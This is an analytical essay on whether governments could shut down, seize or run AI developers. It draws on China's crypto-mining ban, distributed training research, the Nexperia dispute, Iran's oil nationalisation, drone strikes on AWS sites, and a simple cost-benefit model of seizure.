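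China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining began in May 2021, when the State Council promised to clamp down on mining and trading to control financial risks. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Yunnan issued orders against miners. Sichuan, where some miners used to move their machines each summer for the cheap hydropower, joined in on Friday 18 June, Shen and John (2021) reported in *China's cryptocurrency-mining crackdown spreads to Sichuan*. The province's notice gave the local branch of the State Grid until Sunday to close 26 suspected mining companies. Electricity suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, immediately cut off any miners they found and report back within a week, according to Ye and Feng in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop*. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites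 Chinese media reports that all the province's mines lost power at midnight on Sunday.

In September the national planning commission banned new mining projects and made the ban part of its assessment of local governments' energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The following June, a notice from Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to check its customers for mining and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit records. Officials evidently thought some miners had moved into ordinary data centres.

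The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, publishes the best-known figures on where bitcoin is mined. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the shares before the ban, and CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) and the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) cover what followed. The last row uses figures from a company, Hashrate Index, reported in Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

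| Month | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* says the centre's data come from three or four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines, which together covered 32 to 38 per cent of the world's mining. The pools locate their members by internet address, which members can disguise. To go from zero to 22.3 per cent in a month, miners would have had to find or build sites for an enormous number of machines. The centre thinks it more likely that many of them never stopped, hid their locations during July and August, and then became less careful.

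Even so, the power cuts had a large effect. The world's total mining power, which anyone can estimate from bitcoin's public records without knowing where the machines are, reached its low point on 27 June, a week after the Sichuan order, at less than a third of its level before the ban. China's measured share of mining was too small to explain such a steep fall, so the measurement may have been too low, although figures for a single day are also unreliable. The machines then started up again elsewhere, and by late December the total had almost fully recovered. Rauchs found that between April and August the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1.

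Other governments could also shut down miners who had left China. Kazakhstan had power shortages in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in early 2022, and its government raised taxes on mining and began pursuing unregistered miners. By January 2022, Kazakhstan's share of global mining had fallen to 13.2 per cent.

Some mining later returned to China, where it is still illegal. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the research firm CryptoQuant put China's share of mining at 15 to 20 per cent, slightly above Hashrate Index's figure. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. Miners went where electricity was cheap, including parts of Xinjiang that generate more electricity than they can send elsewhere. A source at one manufacturer also pointed to local governments that were short of cash and had built more data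 centres than they could fill.

Beijing could therefore close the large, visible part of a computing industry within weeks, mostly through the electricity companies. It couldn't keep the industry closed once there was money to be made and local officials had a reason to ignore violations. Keeping a single AI developer closed would be easier, because the police could arrest its founder and senior staff. A ban on a whole class of models would be harder to enforce if people had already downloaded them.

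### Why training is harder to scatter

A mining machine works independently, so it doesn't need a fast link to other miners. It receives a small amount of data, guesses, and sends back a few bytes if it succeeds. If it loses power for an hour, its owner loses an hour's income, but other miners are unaffected. Before the ban, many miners moved their machines between provinces every year. Rauchs found that in 2020 Sichuan's share of China's mining rose from 14.9 per cent at the start of the rainy season to 61.1 per cent at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 per cent.

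In ordinary AI training, thousands of accelerators work on one model. Each processes part of the data, they combine their results, and none can start the next step until all have finished. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that one slow or broken device holds up the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

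The accelerators also exchange huge amounts of data. Epoch AI estimated that if people trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way over home internet connections, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

Running a finished model is much more like cryptocurrency mining, since each server can answer requests without communicating with the others. If a state closed a developer's large sites, anyone with the weights could keep running them at small sites, as some miners did. They would have fewer machines to choose from, because an AI server costs far more than a mining machine and the good ones are subject to export controls. Unlike miners, they would also need customers to earn money, which would make them easier to notice.

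### Training across distant sites

Researchers have found ways to train one model in several places, which could eventually make a developer harder to shut down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what this means for regulators, distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who pool machines over the internet. The companies are far ahead, and Google and others have already trained several leading models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could go further, with a ten-gigawatt training run powered by spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants.

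The best-known way to reduce communication between sites is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately on its own share of the data. After a set number of steps, the sites average the changes to their copies. If four sites have raised a parameter by 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003, the average change is 0.002. The method uses this average to update a shared copy, usually adding a push in the direction of earlier updates because that works better than a plain average. Every site then continues training from the shared copy.

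Sites that communicate every 500 training steps, rather than after every step, need 500 times less bandwidth. Epoch AI reports that this made the model only slightly worse in the original experiments. Later versions of the method send the model in pieces while training continues, or round the numbers before sending them. However, the model gets worse as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. On the same trend, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to get the same result.

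These methods still made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes the wait. Once enough groups of chips are ready, a central program collects their updates and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even with software that worked around the broken chips. Splitting the chips into 16 groups raised this to 86 per cent. The team's physical experiments used only thousands of chips. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, with 236 times less bandwidth than the ordinary method, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

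Google wanted training to survive hardware failures, and a police raid on one site would affect the software in much the same way. If a developer had four equal sites in four countries and one government closed the site in its territory, the other three could presumably continue with three-quarters of the computing power. Each would still have a complete copy of the model, so spreading a training run across sites also increases the number of copies a state would have to find. If all four sites were in one country, its government could close them all, but it would have to do so on the same day.

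Training over the internet, which needs no large site, is a long way behind training in large data centres. The biggest such runs up to the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. *Covenant-72B* (2026), published in March, describes what was then the largest collaborative run of this kind. Its participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 before sending them. According to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips, trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, also around a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Clark thought people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

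Macrocosmos later trained a larger one, Orion-100B, on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* says it ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of a central run, and calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. TAO Daily promotes the cryptocurrency network that hosted the project. Its description of the run as the largest is fair by number of parameters but not by amount of computing. At full speed, 48 A100s would need more than 200 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

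Decentralised AI projects have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because it expects getting enough machines to be a bigger problem than bandwidth. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a hundred days. The bitcoin network cost around $30 billion to build, about as much as a one-gigawatt AI site. People built it because the machines paid for themselves, and no decentralised AI project has yet found a comparable way to pay its participants.

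A developer that lost all its large sites could not return to leading-edge training by this route in 2026. It might train a model a few years behind the leading edge if it found enough partners with good machines. Most of those machines would also be in data centres, which other governments could close.

### Keeping data centres at home

American companies have been looking abroad for sites. Uptime Intelligence found that North America's share of the power planned for new giant data centres fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 per cent.

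On 20 November President Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He singled out a project in Finland that he said his administration would not allow, though he said companies could build abroad if they paid (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or date, and admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials.

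His stated reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them", according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). He also wanted the jobs and construction for the United States, where many communities had turned against data centres. The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. None of this was about making developers easier to seize, and it is only modest evidence that governments value having the machines on their own land. The policy was also hardly settled, since the export rule that had taken effect a day earlier exempted American companies from the new licences for sending chips to their own operations in Malaysia or Brazil.

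A tax that worked would still leave more of the developers' machines where American officials could enter the building or cut the power. Washington would lose less control than Beijing over sites abroad, because it can give orders to the American companies that own them. Its letter to Anthropic in June took two models offline for customers worldwide. If Amazon ran a data centre in Finland, the US government could order Amazon to switch it off, but if Amazon refused, only the Finnish police could go in. If a Chinese developer rented from a foreign landlord, Beijing could not give orders to the owner. It would have to rely on the developer's managers, who would need to be in China and willing to cooperate.

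## Whether a state could run what it seized, and what disruption would cost

A state that has a developer's machines, weights and keys still needs people who can operate them. The number of people and the level of skill required depend on whether the state wants to keep the existing model running for its own officials, serve the developer's customers, or train the next model.

### Three tasks after a takeover

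| Task | Machines | Files and keys | Staff | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running for officials | One server with eight accelerators, or a few racks of them | Weights, the key and the software that serves the model | A few good engineers | A state computing centre or almost any cloud company |
| Serve the developer's customers | Tens of thousands of accelerators, usually at several sites | The same, plus customer accounts, billing systems and safety filters | Probably hundreds, in operations, security and support | A large cloud company, most easily one that already hosts the model |
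| Train the next model | A very large site for months | Training code, data and the records of past experiments | Researchers who know why the last model worked | A rival developer, using mostly its own methods |

Keeping a model running is fairly routine work that engineers all over the world do with open-weight models. A government computing centre that already runs a DeepSeek or Moonshot model has most of the skills. A closed model is harder at first, because the operator also needs the code that specifies how the weights fit together. If the developer wrote that code for Google's or Amazon's chips, engineers will have to adapt it before the model runs well on Nvidia's or Huawei's. None of this requires the people who trained the model. The Pentagon ran a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not access, although Anthropic had supplied it willingly and in working order.

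Serving the public takes far more machines, and some of them have to stand idle at quieter times because an operator needs enough accelerators for the busiest hour. In *AI Sovereignty*, a study of what countries need to control their own AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) assume that servers answering requests work 40 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for training servers.

A cloud company could take on most of this work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Claude to their customers, and the big Chinese cloud companies sell access to other companies' models. Keeping the customers would be harder. A German engineering firm that sends its designs to an AI model every day might well stop if a government took over the computers running it.

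The next model is the hardest of the three to get, and a state can't get it by keeping the machines on. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power. A country that can buy good fighter aircraft abroad but can't design and build them will always rely on a foreign partner. They therefore propose measuring a country's strength in AI by the number of recent models it can field as well as by its total computing power. On that measure, a state that captured a model but lost the researchers would have one good model and no team to develop another. It could train new researchers, but Clancy and Naugle expect this to be slow and expensive.

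A rival developer could send researchers, but they would have to stop work on their own next model. The rival would probably gain more from the seizure by taking the accelerators, reading the experiment records and continuing its own work. That could be a good result for the state, but the seized developer would be broken up rather than kept running.

Governments have taken over plenty of companies in other industries, and two of those takeovers went wrong in ways that bear on AI.

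### Nexperia and the factory in Dongguan

In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and other simple chips a year, which often cost a few cents each. Its European factories make the wafers, the discs of silicon that carry the chips. At the time, most of the wafers went to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut them up and packaged the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to the head of its Chinese business in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

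The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued his order on 30 September under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the order barred any change to the company's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Officials believed that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder, was improperly moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign entity.

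A week later, on 7 October, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. Some of Nexperia's own board members had asked the court to investigate the company. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the case as a regular company-law procedure in which ministers had no part. Either way, the head office was now under Dutch control, without any use of physical force.

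China had already responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which cut the rest of the world off from most of the company's finished chips. The managers in China then stopped obeying the head office in Nijmegen. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accuses them of refusing to pay for wafers, taking the company seals (the stamps that make a document binding in China), and opening their own bank accounts for customers to pay into. Nexperia sold some wafers directly to customers instead. The Chinese side called this a cut-off, but Nexperia denied that it had stopped shipping wafers altogether.

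Carmakers ran short of Nexperia chips within weeks. Honda, which had no part in the dispute, stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*. In November the company built 53,646 vehicles in North America, down 61 per cent from 137,161 a year earlier. Honda published those figures without giving a cause, but Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers’ Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025) attributes the company's worldwide fall of 33.7 per cent to the chip shortage. Honda estimated the damage to its annual profit at 150 billion yen, or about US$1 billion (World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*).

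By early November, after a trade deal between Washington and Beijing, China was allowing exports of the chips again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, fifty days after issuing it. The company remained split because the court's measures stayed in force and the Chinese managers continued to act independently. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found that the split had severely disrupted the production chain and put deliveries at risk, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders nexperia probe*.

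A year on, there are in effect two Nexperias. The Chinese one says it was mass-producing chips from larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the European supply stopped. The source is *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (China Daily, 2026), a state newspaper's account of a product launch, so it isn't neutral. But a lawsuit from the Dutch side also suggests that the Chinese supply chain works. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that the Dutch side is seeking US$2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for setting up a competing supply chain in China.

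Nexperia's Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech not to interfere and allowed the court-appointed officials to look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the fines for disobedience could reach €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling is void in China, where a court in Dongguan has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Wingtech also says the officials privately proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outsiders. The officials deny preparing to divide the company.

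Karremans issued his order to make sure Europe could get Nexperia's chips in an emergency, but within a month Europe could not get them. The order was not the only cause, because China's export ban did the immediate damage. The government also thought the technology was already leaving, so the company might have been worth less to Europe in a year without intervention. The European factories and much of the know-how are still there.

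An AI developer with a large foreign branch could split in the same way. A government that replaced the managers at head office would control the branch only if its staff kept following orders, and another government might encourage them to refuse. Whoever held the seals in Dongguan could act, and the same would be true of whoever held the encryption keys at an AI company.

An AI company would split more quickly. Each half of Nexperia needed physical goods from the other, and the Chinese half took most of a year to replace the other's wafers. A foreign branch with its own accelerators and a complete copy of the weights could run the model the same day without further help from head office. But customers could adapt more easily, because many businesses can switch to another AI model in days, whereas a carmaker has to test a new chip before putting it in a car.

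### Iran's oil without buyers

In the spring of 1951 Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the British firm that later became BP. The company ran Iran's oilfields and, at Abadan, the largest refinery in the world. The British government had been collecting more in tax from the company than Iran received in royalties. Iran now had the wells, the pipelines, the refinery and soldiers to guard them, which on the territorial view gave it control of the industry.

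Iran produced about 660,000 barrels of oil a day in 1950. In 1952, the first full year after the takeover, it produced between 20,000 and 30,000, depending on the source, a fall of more than 95 per cent.

The order of events helps explain why. In June 1951 Iranian officials told tanker captains to sign receipts acknowledging that the oil now belonged to Iran's new national company. The captains refused, and the British company sent its tankers away. With no ships to empty them, the storage tanks at Abadan filled up, and the refinery shut down at the end of July, while the British technicians were still in the country. Iran had offered to keep them on, but nearly all refused to work for the new owner, and the last left in early October.

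Iranian engineers then restarted part of the refinery and supplied the home market, which showed they could run what the state had seized, at least on a small scale. But Iran found few buyers abroad. Britain threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and in 1952 it had a tanker, the *Rose Mary*, detained at Aden with a cargo of Iranian crude. A Japanese company, Idemitsu, shipped a cargo to Japan in 1953 and won in a Tokyo court. The big oil companies, which owned most of the tankers, avoided Iranian oil and pumped more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. World output rose by about two million barrels a day between 1950 and 1952, roughly three times what Iran had been producing.

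Exports recovered only after the coup of August 1953, which Britain and the United States backed. Under a 1954 settlement, Iran kept nominal ownership while a group of foreign companies ran the industry. The old British firm held 40 per cent of the group. Iran's oil output passed its 1950 level in about 1957.

The Abadan refinery stopped before the foreign technicians left, so their absence can't explain the whole collapse. The lack of buyers and ships mattered more, at least at first, although Iran would have needed foreign experts, or some years of training, to run the refinery at full capacity. Egypt did better with the Suez Canal, which it nationalised in 1956. Most of the foreign pilots walked out that September, but Egypt kept the ships moving with its own pilots and others it recruited abroad. Shipowners kept using the canal because they had no other short route.

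A seized AI developer would be closer to Abadan than to Suez as long as its customers could go elsewhere. A business that can no longer trust Claude can buy from OpenAI or Google, just as Britain's customers could buy Kuwaiti oil. But an AI model is much more useful than oil to the government that owns it. Iran could burn only a small part of the oil it produced and needed to sell the rest. A state that seized a model could use it in its ministries, army and intelligence services without any foreign buyers, and a naval blockade could not prevent this.

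An AI model also loses its value much faster than oil does. Iran's oil lay in the ground from 1951 to 1954 without deteriorating, so the foreign companies could resume more or less where they had left off. A leading model that nobody improved for three years would be obsolete. A government that settled a dispute with a developer's staff after that long would have to start again from whatever rival developers were doing by then.

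### The drones over Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iran was at war with the United States, and its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes cut users off from working data centres without warning, as a badly planned seizure might.

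AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres that are far enough apart for one to take over if another catches fire or loses power. The UAE region had three, and drone strikes disabled two of them at once. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-fighting systems ruined more equipment. The third zone kept working, but some of its services had trouble because they relied on the other two. At least 25 services were down and 34 more degraded, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026).

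The disruption affected everyday services. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists outages at Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, two payment companies, and Careem, which millions of people in the Emirates use for taxis and food.

How quickly a company recovered depended mostly on whether it had a copy of its data somewhere else and was free to use it. Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The delivery service Talabat and the payment companies were working again within days, while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. EnterpriseAM's own website had also gone down, and its staff moved it to another region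 and restored the missing articles by hand from their own computers.

Many banks, hospitals and public bodies had no such choice because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. Christian explains that they had to wait for the local machines.

Iran struck the sites again later in March and in early April, and AWS warned that repairs would take several months (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). In mid-September, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the region's backup arrangements could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had set up elsewhere by then, according to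 an AWS notice quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

A developer that expected a seizure could learn from Careem and keep a copy of its weights in another country, with a contract for machines there. It could then be serving customers again by the next morning. But moving an AI service is harder than moving a taxi app because, as the head of an American cloud consultancy told Haranas, computing capacity for AI is scarce. The developer might restore a small part of its service overnight and need months to restore the rest.

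The banks' position is more worrying for a government. If the law required a ministry to keep its AI tools at one national site, a raid on that site would disrupt the ministry most. Officials planning the raid would also have to find out which unrelated services shared the building. Even AWS, which built the region, had trouble in a zone that no drone had touched.

Police can do far less damage than drones if they leave the servers on, keep the cooling running and copy the files before moving anything. But a state that then gathered everything it had seized at one large campus would create a target. In April Iran threatened to destroy Stargate, a US$30 billion AI data centre in the UAE, but did not do so. Clancy and Naugle expect data centres that serve armed forces to go on target lists, as airfields and missile silos did in the Cold War.

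### When a seizure would pay

Simple algebra can show how these costs add up. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government is known to use it.

Let V be the value to the state of a developer operating normally, and s the share of that value left after a takeover. D is the cost of the disruption, and L is the loss the state expects if it leaves the developer alone. L might be the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

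If the state leaves the company alone, it ends up with V − L. If it seizes the company, it ends up with sV − D. Seizure pays when the second amount is larger:

sV − D > V − L

which is the same as

L > (1 − s)V + D

If V = 100, s = 0.4 and D = 10, the state destroys 60 of the 100 by taking the company over and loses another 10 to disruption. It should go ahead only if it expects to lose more than 70 by doing nothing.

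The result depends heavily on s, which depends on how many of the three tasks the state can manage. Suppose 10 of the 100 comes from officials' own use of the existing model, 30 from serving customers and 60 from future models.

| What survives the takeover | s | Seizure pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 110 |
| Officials' own use of the model | 0.1 | 100 |
| That and all the customers | 0.4 | 70 |
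| Those and half the value of future models | 0.7 | 40 |
| Everything | 1 | 10 |

If a government sees a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000, L is 50. It should then seize the company if the company's researchers would stay and do reasonably good work (s = 0.7), but not if they would leave (s = 0.4).

V is the developer's value to the state, which may be much less than its stock market value. Iran received so little from its oil company in 1950 that it had less to lose than the output figures suggest. Where several developers are about equally good, V should also exclude whatever the others could replace. The Pentagon moved its work from Claude to other models in a little over seven months, so one developer among several might be worth 20 to the state rather than 100. Even if a seizure destroyed all of that value, the threshold would be only 30. A government that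 wants denial and has other suppliers is in this position, as Beijing is with most Chinese labs.

D depends on whose losses the government counts. Most of the cost of the Nexperia affair seems to have fallen on carmakers and their workers, many of them in Mexico, the United States and Japan, who had no vote in the Netherlands. Foreign companies that lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 also had no vote in America. A government that ignores losses abroad will set D too low from the world's point of view, and may set it too low from its own if another country retaliates, as China did over Nexperia.

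The rule also assumes that seizure removes all of L, which may be far too optimistic. If a copy of a dangerous model has an even chance of surviving in other hands, seizure might remove only half the expected loss. A takeover would then be worthwhile only if L exceeded 140, rather than 70.

A state can usually take measures milder than seizure. Suppose L is 80, above the threshold of 70, and a licence condition would remove 60 per cent of it at a cost of 5. The state would then face a remaining expected loss of 32 plus the cost of 5, or 37, whereas seizure would cost it 70. A government should therefore work out L after allowing for milder measures, which in peacetime will often bring L below the threshold. In a war, milder measures may be too slow and L may be much higher, but D may also be much higher, since the army could be using the model at the time.

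Officials would have to guess all four numbers, and they would probably get s most wrong. They can't test it in advance, because asking staff whether they would stay after a takeover would reveal that one was coming. Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, made a similar guess in 1951 when he thought the West needed Iran's oil too much to do without it for long.
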